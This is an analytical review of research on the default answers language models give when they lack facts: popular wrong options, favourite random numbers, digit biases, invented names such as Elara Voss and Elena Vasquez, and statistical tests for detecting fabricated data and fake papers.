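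The most striking results largely follow from the design. When every wrong option was more popular than the right one, the correlation between picking a popular option and being correct averaged −0.88. A model that picked at random would also have a strongly negative correlation, because the correct option is always the least popular. The paper also reports that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time in the hardest setting, but that figure is for one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It got 69% of those questions wrong, and every wrong option was more popular than the right one.

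Accuracy is a fairer test, and across the 22 models it hardly changed with the popularity of the wrong options. It averaged 42.5% when the wrong options were random, 43.8% when they were all more popular than the right answer, and 43.3% when they were all less popular. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some very famous options are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. This could hide a tendency to choose popular names, but the averages alone don't show one.

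The team's other controls leave the same doubt. About 29% of the errors with popular wrong options were on questions that the same model got right when the wrong options were obscure. This doesn't show that popularity caused those errors, because average accuracy was almost the same in both versions, so roughly as many questions must have changed in the opposite direction. In another check, five models first answered without seeing any options. On the questions they got right, they then chose the right option only 52% of the time when the wrong ones were popular. This shows that a model can know an answer and still choose another, but it compares free recall with multiple choice, not popular options with obscure ones.

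Better evidence comes from a smaller test of commercial models on 874 questions that require several steps of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% with random wrong options, 58.7% with popular ones and 67.3% with obscure ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. The questions and right answers stayed the same, and accuracy changed as expected if the models favor popular names. The gap of about nine points between popular and obscure options is substantial, though far less dramatic than a correlation of −0.88.

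One version of the test replaced the right answer with "none of the above" and offered one very popular name and two obscure ones. Models chose "none of the above" only 11% of the time and the popular name 34% of the time. The two obscure names got the remaining 55%, about 27% each, so popularity seems to have given a name a modest advantage. The bigger problem was that models rarely rejected all the names, which resembles the habit of guessing instead of answering "I don't know".

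Abdallah and colleagues also built a correction that lowers the probability of popular options. When the right answer was always the least popular option, where such a penalty is bound to help, the correction raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8%. With random wrong options, it raised accuracy from 42.5% to 49.6%. The second gain is more informative, but it also depends on the mix of questions. Most of the right answers in these sets were fairly obscure, so penalizing popular names would help even a model that had no preference for them.

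### Fame or association?

An answer can be popular because it is famous in general or because it often appears with something in the question. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) gives an example of the second kind. A model was wrong about which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The paper attributes the error to how often computer scientists are associated with the ACM, a computing society. It measured how often each answer occurs together with the phrase "computer scientist", relative to how often either occurs at all. The wrong answer scored 0.0785 and the right one 0.0099. This is a single case, but it suggests that a model's default can be what is typical of computer scientists rather than of people in general.

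Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this idea on a larger scale. They found pairs of scientists with very similar careers, wrote a short biography that fits both, and added one fact that rules out one of them. For example, one biography describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten. The models were given only the scientists' names as options and had to recall everything else about them.

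Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for the version of DeepSeek V3.2 that does not reason before answering. Gemini's rate may be low partly because it helped write the questions. The team asked separately about the deciding fact, such as whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. With little time to think, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist. Across all models and settings, the share ranged from 36% to 80%. Some of those right answers could be luck, since random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. But when the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, the errors almost disappeared. The models could compare facts given in the prompt, but often did not recall them when choosing between two names.

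Hu and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between a common association and the fact that should decide the question. Their main theorem says, roughly,

P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (π_s / π*) × (c_s / c*)

where π_s and π* are the frequencies in the training data of the shortcut association and the correct one, and c_s and c* are the probabilities with which each association leads to its answer. If the shortcut is common enough, it wins even when the prompt supports the other answer. But the proof assumes that the wording of the prompt does not change the balance between the two candidates. This assumption does much of the work, because the whole point of the prompt is to give a fact that should change the balance. The team also could not count associations in the models' private training data, so the experiment fits the theorem without testing its central quantity.

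The study did test whether general fame explained the errors, and found that it did not. The researchers scored each scientist by the page views, length and number of external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of all questions but in only 45% to 57% of the questions that models got wrong. GPT-5.2, given more time to think, was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise. Famous people may be easier to rule out because models have more information about them. Hu and colleagues conclude that the pull toward a wrong answer comes from links between a person and a particular award, institution or field.

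The same conflict can arise without obscure facts. In one example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These errors show that models can give a habitual answer even when the prompt contains the information needed to reject it. They are not fabricated details, because the models already have the knowledge the questions require.

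Another experiment counts against a simple preference for famous answers. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, counted names in the text collection released with the OLMo models, instead of using Wikipedia as a stand-in, and then asked models about the same relationship in both directions. One OLMo model agreed that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego. In general, models recognised a fact more readily when the common name came first and the rare one second. If models always favoured famous names as answers, the question ending with Diego should have been easier. But the experiment tested whether models agree with a statement, and a model asked to name Raul's siblings might still fall back on a famous footballer.

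### What happens when researchers change the training data

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with 163 million parameters, to answer questions such as which of two countries has the larger area, and changed how often names appeared in training. A model could choose "France" over "Brazil" because France appears about three times as often in the training text, or because it comes first in the question. To separate these effects, the researchers predicted each model's choices from the names' frequencies, their order and the true areas, then measured how much worse the predictions became without each of these.

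The models first favoured the more frequent name. Later they favoured the name in a certain position, and finally, if the training data contained enough examples of the task, they learned to compare the areas. The preference for frequent names peaked after about 200 training steps and faded by step 1,000. Frequency is a reasonable first guide to area, because countries that people write about more tend to be larger (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales).

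In natural text, a few countries receive most of the mentions. When the researchers balanced the mentions across countries, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when they also balanced the practice examples they had added to the text. Of these experiments, this one provides the most direct evidence that frequency in the training data causes a preference for popular answers. The evidence is imperfect because balancing the countries meant choosing different documents, which changed the subject matter as well as the number of mentions.

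The same order appeared in OLMo-2 32B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. At the model's earliest public checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The researchers did not retrain this model on different data, so they could only observe the pattern.

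The models that failed to learn the task may be the most relevant to fabricated details. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 never learned to compare countries by area, and they switched from choosing the more popular name to choosing by position in the list of options. A model that lacks the facts can therefore fall back on something other than popularity, at least when the question offers another easy cue. Open questions have no list of options, so models might rely on popularity for longer there, but the experiment cannot show whether they do. Frequency still had some effect in the small models, which remained more accurate late in training when the right answer was also the more frequent name.

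### From choosing an answer to inventing one

Multiple-choice tests leave out the step in which a model makes up a detail. A model asked an open question about a botanist's birthplace has to come up with an answer itself, whereas in a multiple-choice test the researchers supply the candidates. If the model's usual guess is Los Angeles and Los Angeles is not on the list, the test cannot detect that default. If the list contains three celebrities the model would never have mentioned, the test may lead it to a wrong answer it would not give in ordinary use. The list also includes the right answer, which a model may recognise even if it could not have recalled it. Abdallah and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work, and Hu and colleagues say that their tests do not cover open-ended fabrication. Their experiments support the idea that models can choose familiar associations over the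 truth, but they cannot show how often invented details are typical ones.

An experiment by Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, comes closer to free invention but still has a known right answer. The researchers took a model's pattern of internal activity when it processes a concept, such as bread, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" in this way, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. They used 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

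Both models often reported an injected thought but named the wrong one. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 specific wrong guesses and was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess, at 21.3%. Each of the 821 concepts made up only about 0.1% of the set, so "apple" was heavily overrepresented in both models' wrong guesses. "Dog" came second for Qwen and third for Llama.

Even with the "apple" guesses removed, Qwen's wrong words were more concrete than the injected concepts, by 4.06 to 3.70 on a concreteness scale from psychology. They were also more pleasant. Llama's wrong guesses were more concrete, more pleasant and more common in ordinary language than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence that the models detected a disturbance without identifying its content, and then gave a default answer.

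This is strong evidence that a model can fall back on a common value when it has to report something it cannot identify, but the situation is artificial. Injection disrupts a model's processing, sometimes badly enough to produce garbled text, and the injected pattern makes some words more likely. The researchers chose the 821 concepts to cover a wide range of frequencies, so the gap between guesses and correct answers depends partly on that choice. A model that cannot recall a person's birthplace also has more information to guess from, such as the person's name, nationality and profession.

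The default word also depended on how the request was worded. Without any injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% when told to "Name a word" but only 2.4% when told to "Pick a random word". Llama gave "apple" only 0.01% in response to "Name a word" and ranked "Cloud" higher, yet "apple" was still its most common wrong guess about an injected thought. When Qwen was given the full question about injected thoughts without an injection, the probability of "apple" stayed below 0.02% at every layer. Asking a model for a random word is therefore an unreliable way to predict which word it will give when asked to report a fact.

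## Experiments on invented numbers and dates

A model that lacks a statistic may give the same few round numbers over and over. In *What can LLM tell us about cities?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked a model for the mining output of 245 Chinese cities. It answered "50" for 176 cities and "5" for another 54, so two values made up 94% of its answers. The model was apparently GPT-4o, because the study's other main model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave unusable answers to this question.

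Real output varies from city to city, so the drift toward these two values is very large. The answers were also nearly worthless as estimates, with a root-mean-square error of 330, slightly worse than the 324 from giving every city the true average. Yet an answer of "50" for a single city would not look odd.

When the team asked the model about mining in Tianjin 100 times, its answers varied far more than its 100 answers about COVID-19 in Los Angeles, a subject on which it did well. A model can therefore have a strong default across many questions and still give different answers when one question is repeated.

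### Defaults that hide what a model has learned

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), researchers at the Bank of England, found a similar pattern in statistics about US counties. In *Revealing economic facts*, they had models complete sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". Llama 3 8B gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. For the other statistics they plotted, its answers clustered on a few values, which is consistent with blind guessing.

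But the team found that the model contained more information than its answers showed. They trained a simple linear model to estimate each statistic from Llama's internal activity, then tested it on states left out of its training. For the number of businesses per 100,000 people, Llama's written answers had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the true values, while the linear model's estimates reached 0.68. A model that gives a default answer may therefore still have enough information for a rough estimate.

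Some of the written answers were also useful, with correlations of 0.65 for unemployment and 0.71 for life expectancy. A person who estimates unemployment rates to the nearest half point will also repeat a few values, and the estimates may still be good. Repetition is more suspicious when the answers don't follow real differences, as with the mining figures.

Models also tend to give round numbers when they make judgements. In *CBEval* (2024), a model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100 and gave multiples of 5 disproportionately often. But a grade has no exact true value, and human teachers also favour multiples of 5, so this is weaker evidence about invented facts.

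### Random numbers are a poor guide to invented statistics

Models differ in which numbers they produce most often when asked for a random one. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) sent 75,600 requests to six models in seven languages. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Phi-4 each chose 7 about 80% of the time. For numbers from 1 to 100, the most common choices were 37, 47 and 73.

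In Ansari's tests, open models shared the same most common value only when the range was small. The table covers 33 combinations of an instruction-tuned model and a prompt format.

| Range | Most common favourite | Combinations with that favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 30 of 33 |
| 1 to 10 | 7 | 28 of 33 |
| 1 to 20 | 14 | 12 of 33 |
| 1 to 30 | 17 | 14 of 33 |
| 1 to 100 | 42 | 13 of 33 |

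The tuned models almost never chose the first or last number in the range. The numbers they chose most often were also hard to predict from the same models' choices before tuning. Before tuning, Qwen3-1.7B's most likely number from 1 to 30 was 17, with a probability of 18%. After tuning, it gave 15 a probability of 99% and almost never chose 17. A count of how often each number appears in the original training text would not have predicted this change.

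The language of the prompt can also affect which number a model chooses. At the highest temperature that Coronado-Blázquez tested, Gemini 2.0 chose 7 every time in English but only 34% of the time in Japanese. The wording of the request may matter too. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked for "a number between 1 and 30", without the word "random". Qwen3-8B split its probability almost evenly between 15 (53%) and 17 (47%), whereas in Ansari's test it gave 17 a probability of about 98%. The text leading up to the number also differed between the two studies, so the missing word may not fully explain the difference.

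Huang and Liu then showed that changing a single neuron can change a model's favourite number. They asked Qwen3-4B for a number from 1 to 40 in 16 new wordings, and it answered 17 2% of the time. When they set the neuron's activity to zero, the figure rose to 77%. The experiment identifies a point where researchers can control the choice, but it doesn't explain where the preference came from.

These favourites would hardly help catch invented statistics. Tuned models avoid round numbers when asked for a random number, but a model asked for a city's mining output answered 50 most of the time. Checking for 37, 42 and 73 would have missed nearly all of those answers.

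### Thin evidence on dates and percentages

Direct evidence about invented dates is much weaker. Of the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, one was the first of a month and another the fifteenth. The model may tend to produce such days, but it is easy to find a pattern in three dates after seeing them. Kalai and colleagues also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation. None gave the right title or year, but three answers are too few to show which years models tend to invent.

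Coronado-Blázquez came across some invented dates by accident. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in about 30% of calls this reasoning included the idea of using personal information, such as the model's birthday, to produce a random number. In one case the model gave its birthday as the 15th. Coronado-Blázquez quotes this as an example and does not count which days the model gave.

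For a proper test, researchers would ask models for the birthdays of several hundred obscure people and compare the wrong answers with the true dates. They would also need to check whether models give too many dates on the first or fifteenth of a month, or too many years ending in 0 or 5. Audits of false references provide some data on publication years, but those years also depend on the subject and on the age of the model's training data.

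*CBEval* offers only indirect evidence about percentages. GPT-4o-mini chose between two stocks as the stated percentage loss changed from 0 to 100. Its preference for one stock jumped at multiples of 10, when it should have fallen steadily as the loss grew. The researchers supplied these percentages, so the result doesn't show that the model would invent round ones.

### Benford's law and wrong digits

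Some researchers have looked for habits in single digits instead of whole numbers. In many collections of real figures, small first digits are much more common than large ones. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This gives 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Growth explains the difference. A town that grows by 7% a year takes about ten years to go from 1,000 people to 2,000, but only about a year and a half to go from 9,000 to 10,000, so its population begins with 1 for much longer than with 9.

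In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) asked whether models learn this pattern and make mistakes because of it. They confirmed that digits in a large collection of training text roughly follow the law. They then built a benchmark of seven kinds of arithmetic problem, with more than 1,000 examples of each, in which the digits 0 to 9 appear equally often in the correct answers. A model with no digit bias should therefore produce each digit about 10% of the time.

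All six open models tested produced too many small digits, especially 1, and the skew was stronger in wrong answers. Across Mistral-7B's wrong answers, the first digit that differed from the correct answer closely followed Benford's law. The model seems to fall back on common digits when it is unsure, but ordinary arithmetic mistakes could produce some of the same skew. For example, a model that multiplies the wrong pair of numbers still gets a product, and products tend to begin with small digits.

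To test for a cause, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most strongly favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. In one example, a model asked to divide 5,856 by 366 answered 161. With the neurons off, it correctly answered 16. Across four models and four types of problem, the change made the digit 1 less common every time and corrected between 0.2% and 5% of the answers.

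The change also made some correct answers wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B on problems about roots, it corrected 5.0% of answers, yet accuracy fell by 0.8 points, so it must have spoiled about 5.8%. Over all the models and tasks, accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.3 points. The experiment shows that these neurons affect which digits a model writes and can cause particular errors, but not that digit bias causes a large share of errors. Shao and colleagues also say they have not established that the training text causes the bias, which would require changing that text.

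These are errors in arithmetic problems that contain everything needed to find the answer, whereas a model that invents a statistic, such as a city's mining output, is missing a fact. The bias also does not appear in every request for a number. Coronado-Blázquez points out that if models simply copied digit frequencies, they would often choose 1 as a random number from 1 to 5. They almost never did, except for Gemini 2.0 in Japanese.

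If invented statistics followed Benford's law, testing for it would not expose them, because true statistics often follow it too. A model that had learned the law from its training text would produce numbers that pass the test. Failing the test would not prove fabrication either, because the law works best for figures that span several orders of magnitude. It fails for adult heights in centimetres, for example, because nearly all of them begin with 1.

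The result can also depend on the choice of statistical test. In *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law*, one version of the chi-squared test flagged data with known problems and another did not. With very large samples, a test can reject the law over small deviations, as happened when *Benford's Law as a Distributional Prior for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) applied a standard test to the internal weights of a language model.

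### Tests on fabricated datasets

Final digits are often more useful than first digits for detecting invented numbers. If an instrument counts several thousand cells, the last digit of the count should be close to random, so each digit should appear about 10% of the time. *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Data* (2013) applied this test to cell and colony counts from one laboratory. One investigator's final digits were far from uniform, while the other investigators' digits fitted the expected pattern.

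The same idea helped to expose an early dataset made with a language model. In 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare used GPT-4 to create data for a fake trial of eye surgery. The magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reported that Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu examined the data and found too many patients whose ages ended in 7 or 8. Many patients' names did not match their recorded sex, and eye measurements from before and after surgery were not correlated. This single dataset can't show whether the ages reflect models' tendency to choose 7 as a random number, and that tendency would not explain the 8s.

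Better instructions can remove most of these signs. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make 12 datasets for fictional eye studies, then ran 304 checks on them and found 103 problems. Seven were repetitive patterns in final digits, 12 were mismatches between names and sex, and 12 were first visits that fell on weekends. The weekend visits appeared because the model spread its invented dates over the whole week, while real clinics see most patients on weekdays. This is a different kind of error from falling back on common values.

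The team then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding such mistakes and made 12 more datasets. The number of problems fell from 103 to 14, and four of the new datasets passed every check. Real summary statistics also help. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, GPT-4o produced surgical data that closely matched a real dataset when the prompt included that dataset's averages and other statistics. A careful forger can therefore remove a digit habit, but someone who asks an ordinary question and gets an invented figure has not tried to hide anything.

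Fabricated data can also be too regular. In *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), a language model generated measurements from an electrical experiment. The noise looked plausible, and voltage and current rose together as they should. But the resistances deviated from Ohm's law by only about 10⁻¹⁷ ohm, compared with about 10⁻³ ohm in real measurements. The smaller figure is about the size of a computer's rounding error, which suggests the numbers came from a formula.

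In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) looked for similar signs in scientific papers. They used GPT-4o to write 976 fake papers on language processing, with invented results, and compared them with 1,012 real ones. The numbers in the fake tables were often too repetitive or too neatly sorted, and the differences between neighbouring values were less consistent than in real tables.

The team also used a language model to score how predictable each table's headings and digits were. Fake headings were about as predictable as real ones, but the digits in fake tables were less predictable relative to their headings. So numbers can repeat within a table without being the ones a model would score as most likely there.

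A classifier that combined these signs reached an AUROC of 0.987 on papers by GPT-4o and 0.883 on papers by GPT-5.2, which it had not seen in training. Three doctoral students reached only 0.66, but they judged 50 separate tables, while the classifier had the advantage of judging whole papers with several tables each. The classifier also used the size and layout of the tables, and the fake papers all followed a set template, so part of its success may come from the template rather than the invented numbers.

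### How many numbers a digit test needs

A digit test compares shares, which are unreliable in small samples. Suppose an investigator suspects, before seeing the data, that a model overuses 7 as a final digit. Suppose also that 10% of the numbers in true data end in 7, while 15% do in the model's data. With n numbers, the standard error of the share is √(0.1 × 0.9/n), or 0.3/√n, for true data and √(0.15 × 0.85/n), or about 0.357/√n, for the model's data.

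The investigator wants to flag true data no more than 5% of the time, counting digits that are too rare as well as too common. This puts the upper limit 1.96 standard errors above 10%. To catch the model's data 80% of the time, the same limit must be 0.84 standard errors below 15%. The two distances have to fit into the gap of 5 percentage points:

0.05 = (1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.357)/√n

The solution is a sample of n ≈ 316, in which about 32 numbers would end in 7 if they were true and about 47 if they were invented. With only 20 numbers, the expected counts would be 2 and 3, and a true dataset would have three or more numbers ending in 7 about a third of the time.

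An investigator who notices an unusual digit only after looking at the data needs more numbers, because any of the ten digits could have stood out by chance. Dividing the 5% error rate by ten to allow for this raises the requirement to about 520 numbers. Invented numbers are much harder to detect when they are mixed with true ones. If only one number in ten is invented, the share of 7s rises from 10% to 10.5%, and the original test would need nearly 29,000 numbers. A clinical dataset may contain enough numbers for the simpler tests, but a typical chatbot answer contains only a handful.

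## The names models invent and where they turn up

A single name can reveal that a text is AI-written, because some names that models favour rarely occur elsewhere. A model's preference for certain digits is much weaker evidence, and an investigator may need hundreds of numbers to detect it. But nearly all the research on names uses requests for fictional people, and models may supply different names in place of missing facts.

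### Favourite names for fictional experts

Brzozowski and Chung gave models 30 prompts that each asked for one fictional expert, such as a marine biologist described in a short biography. Another 30 asked for two people, such as a paper's co-authors, and a third set asked for three. Brzozowski and Chung tested nine versions of Claude, several of GPT and one of Gemini, and counted the responses that contained particular names.

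The most common names differed by model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its responses about one expert, and Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova together in 37% of its responses about two. The highest rates for any Claude version were 67% for Elena Vasquez alone and 23% for Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen. GPT's most common name was Elara Voss, at 23%, and no second name regularly appeared with it.

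The table converts the percentages for Claude into numbers of responses out of 30, with the oldest version first.

| Claude version | One expert: Elena Vasquez | Two experts: Elena Vasquez | Two experts: Marcus Chen | Two experts: both names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 7 |
| Opus 4 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
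| Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Brzozowski and Chung describe the decline of the name Elena Vasquez as monotonic, but its count in responses about one expert fell to 2 with Sonnet 4.5 and rose to 9 with Opus 4.5. They also give its peak as 73% in one passage but 67% in their tables. With only 30 prompts, a difference between 7 and 9 could easily be chance, but a fall from 20 to 2 is too large for that. They take the decline as evidence that Anthropic actively suppressed the names. The counts can't establish this, because a change in training data could have unintentionally had the same effect.

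They also report that the two names occur together far more often than chance would predict. In Sonnet 4, Vasquez appeared in 18 of 30 responses and Chen in 9. If the model chose them independently, both would appear in about 5 responses, but they appeared together in 7. Across all nine versions, 26 responses contained both names, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The names seem to be linked, but some of the excess may come from the prompts, since a prompt that brings out one default name may also bring out the other.

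The name a model gives most often also depends on how the character is described. In *AI Names*, Jochen Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel, 100 times for each of nine kinds of character. It named the software developer Marcus Chen all 100 times. For a plumber it gave 46 different names, and the most common, Mario Castellano, came up 17 times. For "the protagonist" it gave 55 different names. It gave a woman living in York the first name Eleanor every time, with 15 different surnames, and named a man living there Thomas 99 times.

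The same version of Claude never used the name Marcus Chen in Brzozowski and Chung's 30 responses about one expert. A model can therefore use the same name every time for one profession without a set of prompts about scientists revealing it.

### Common in model output, rare elsewhere

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, with no further instructions, 5,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the word "lighthouse", and seven occupations, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian. Lighthouses appeared in just over half.

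Hamilton and Mimno chose these words because they were so common in the same 20,000 stories, so the figure was bound to be high. But people use the words far less. Judging by the counts for each word, at most 1.4% of 272,600 human-written stories from a Reddit forum contain any of them. The next table shows how often four of the words occur per million words.

| | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | Fiction in OLMo 3's later training data |
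|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Hamilton and Mimno found little difference between models overall, but the names varied by model. Elias came mostly from Gemini, Mara from GPT and Elara from OLMo, the Allen Institute's model. Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom used any of the three, but it mentioned lighthouses more often than the other models.

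The Allen Institute publishes OLMo's training data, so the researchers could look there for the source of the habit. The words were rare in the pretraining text. Of the 78,958 stories in the data for later training, 3,053 contained at least one of them. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories among the examples that OLMo learned to imitate, 8.0% of those among the preferred answers in its preference data, and 10.9% of those in the reinforcement learning data. The words were most concentrated in the stages that reward some answers over others, although most of the 3,053 stories came from the examples OLMo learned to imitate.

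Hamilton and Mimno suggest that these few stories had an outsized influence because tuning steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the others. Preference tuning could also have amplified names that were already slightly favoured. Neither explanation has direct support yet, because the researchers did not retrain OLMo without the stories, and the other three companies' training data is private. A language model may have written some of the stories, since more than half of the 3,053 come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets derived from it.

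A default value can therefore be rare in the world. Elara, for example, is very common in the models' stories but very unusual in published novels. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) compared the names of characters in 44,782 stories, written by 20 models in four languages, with official name registers. In English, Spanish and German, none of the models' five most common names was among the register's five most common. None of the models' most common English names was even in the US register's top 100. In French, Leo was first on both lists, but it made up 16.6% of the models' characters and only 0.7% of births.

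Elara Voss is an extreme case, because the full name seems not to have existed before language models. In 2025, the journalist Max Read reported finding no public record of an American with that name and no character called that in any book published before 2023. The earliest example he found online was a description of a "visionary physicist" from August 2023. By the time he wrote, Amazon had 62 books credited to an Elara Voss, including word-search puzzles, a travel guide to Kraków and a book that recommends treating cancer with ivermectin. Read suggests the name may come from two video-game characters, Lilian Voss in *World of Warcraft* and Elara Dorne in *Star Wars: The Old Republic*, because fans have written so much about both games, but no one has tested this explanation.

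A default that is rare in the world is much better for detection than a common one. "Elara" appeared in 13.1% of the stories in Hamilton and Mimno's experiment and in only 3 of the 272,600 Reddit stories. Suppose that models wrote 1,000 of the stories in a collection of 100,000, and that models and people use the name at these rates. If every story containing "Elara" were flagged, about 131 of the models' stories would be caught along with about one story by a person, so more than 99% of the flags would be right. In the earlier example of typical years, only one flag in seven was right. However, this test would miss 87% of the models' stories, and it would show only that a model probably wrote a story, not whether the story is false.

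### Following the names onto the web

Brzozowski and Chung also searched Google for the names each model used most. Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen both appeared in the title or description of 89% of the 515 pages collected for Claude. Both of Gemini's names appeared in 62% of 714 pages, and Elara Voss appeared in all 816 pages collected for GPT. These rates largely reflect the search terms. Every query about Elara Voss contained her name, so the 100% rate shows only that Google returned matching pages. Gemini's rate is lower at least partly because several queries included only one of the two names. None of the figures measures what share of pages with these names are AI-written, or what share of AI-written pages contain them.

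Some individual pages are more convincing. A Spanish-language site about volcanoes introduces Dr. Elena Vasquez and Dr. Marcus Chen as its experts. A Toronto therapy practice lists an Elena Vasquez and a Sarah Chen among its staff, with portraits from a stock-photo site. But the names can also spread without a model. One website template uses Elena Vasquez as the placeholder name for a satisfied customer, so a business that forgets to replace the text will publish the name.

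The researchers added a comparison group for ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers. They searched for pages containing at least two of the surnames Vasquez, Chen, Okafor, Thorne, Petrova and Voss. For comparison, they searched for pages containing two surnames of similar origin that models are not known to favour, such as Ramirez, Liu and Fletcher. The comparison surnames appeared together on 2 to 11 pages a month between 2024 and 2026. The monthly count for the surnames models favour started at a similar level, rose sharply in December 2025 and reached 62 pages in April 2026.

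The search for the models' names was more thorough than the search for the comparison surnames. The researchers ran 36 queries for the models' names, some of which used full names, and took up to 30 results for each. For the comparison surnames, they ran only 15 queries and took just the first page of results. If a page held 10 results, as in the main search, the first search could return about seven times as many results as the second. This could account for much of the gap in April 2026, though it doesn't obviously explain why the count rose so suddenly.

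All six surnames rose together in December 2025, although they come from three model families with different release dates. This timing counts against Brzozowski and Chung's proposal that a name can help date a text to the period when a particular model was in use. They attribute the rise to producers of fake papers who adopted names from several models at once. One ResearchGate paper lists Gemini's Aris Thorne and Claude's Elena Vasquez as co-authors.

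The best evidence comes from Zenodo, a repository run by CERN that gives each upload a DOI, the permanent identifier that academic papers use. The researchers searched it for two journal titles, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, that do not match any journal in the main registry of academic publications. They found 1,661 records and excluded six genuine papers from a journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 had publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the registration system's timestamps showed that 99% of them were registered in March or April 2026.

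Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author in these records, even though the search did not include her name. Leaving it out avoided most of the circularity of the Google searches, but not all of it, because the researchers took the two journal titles from papers they had found by searching for models' favourite names.

### What a list of names would miss

Vasquez was the most frequent author on Zenodo, but a search for her name would have found only 77 of the 1,655 records, or fewer than 5%. The next four authors were Liam Chen with 74 records, Sofia Jensen with 48, Sofia Rodriguez with 40 and Julian Styles with 39. A search for all five names would have found at most 17% of the records. Of these five authors, only Vasquez had stood out in the tests of the models.

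Names led to some suspicious papers, and the rest of the records were found because they shared a nonexistent journal. The suspicious papers gave two journal titles, which led to 1,655 records. Eight Italian-sounding names also appeared on exactly 17 papers each, a pattern visible only across the whole collection. It suggests that a program was rotating through a list of authors.

A name on the list can also belong to a real person. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that people called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen exist, and they treated an author as invented only if they could find nobody of that name in the stated field at the stated institution. A familiar name is a reason to run that check but can't replace it. How often the name alone would wrongly flag a real author is unknown, and the Zenodo collection can't be used to estimate this because almost everything in it was fake, regardless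 of the author's name.

Lists also go out of date. A search for Elena Vasquez would find two-thirds of Claude Sonnet 4's responses about one expert, but only 2 of 30 from Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4 was released in May 2025. Before Vasquez, Claude's usual expert was Elena Rodriguez. Brzozowski and Chung note that Priya replaced Elena as a favourite first name in later versions, but they give no counts.

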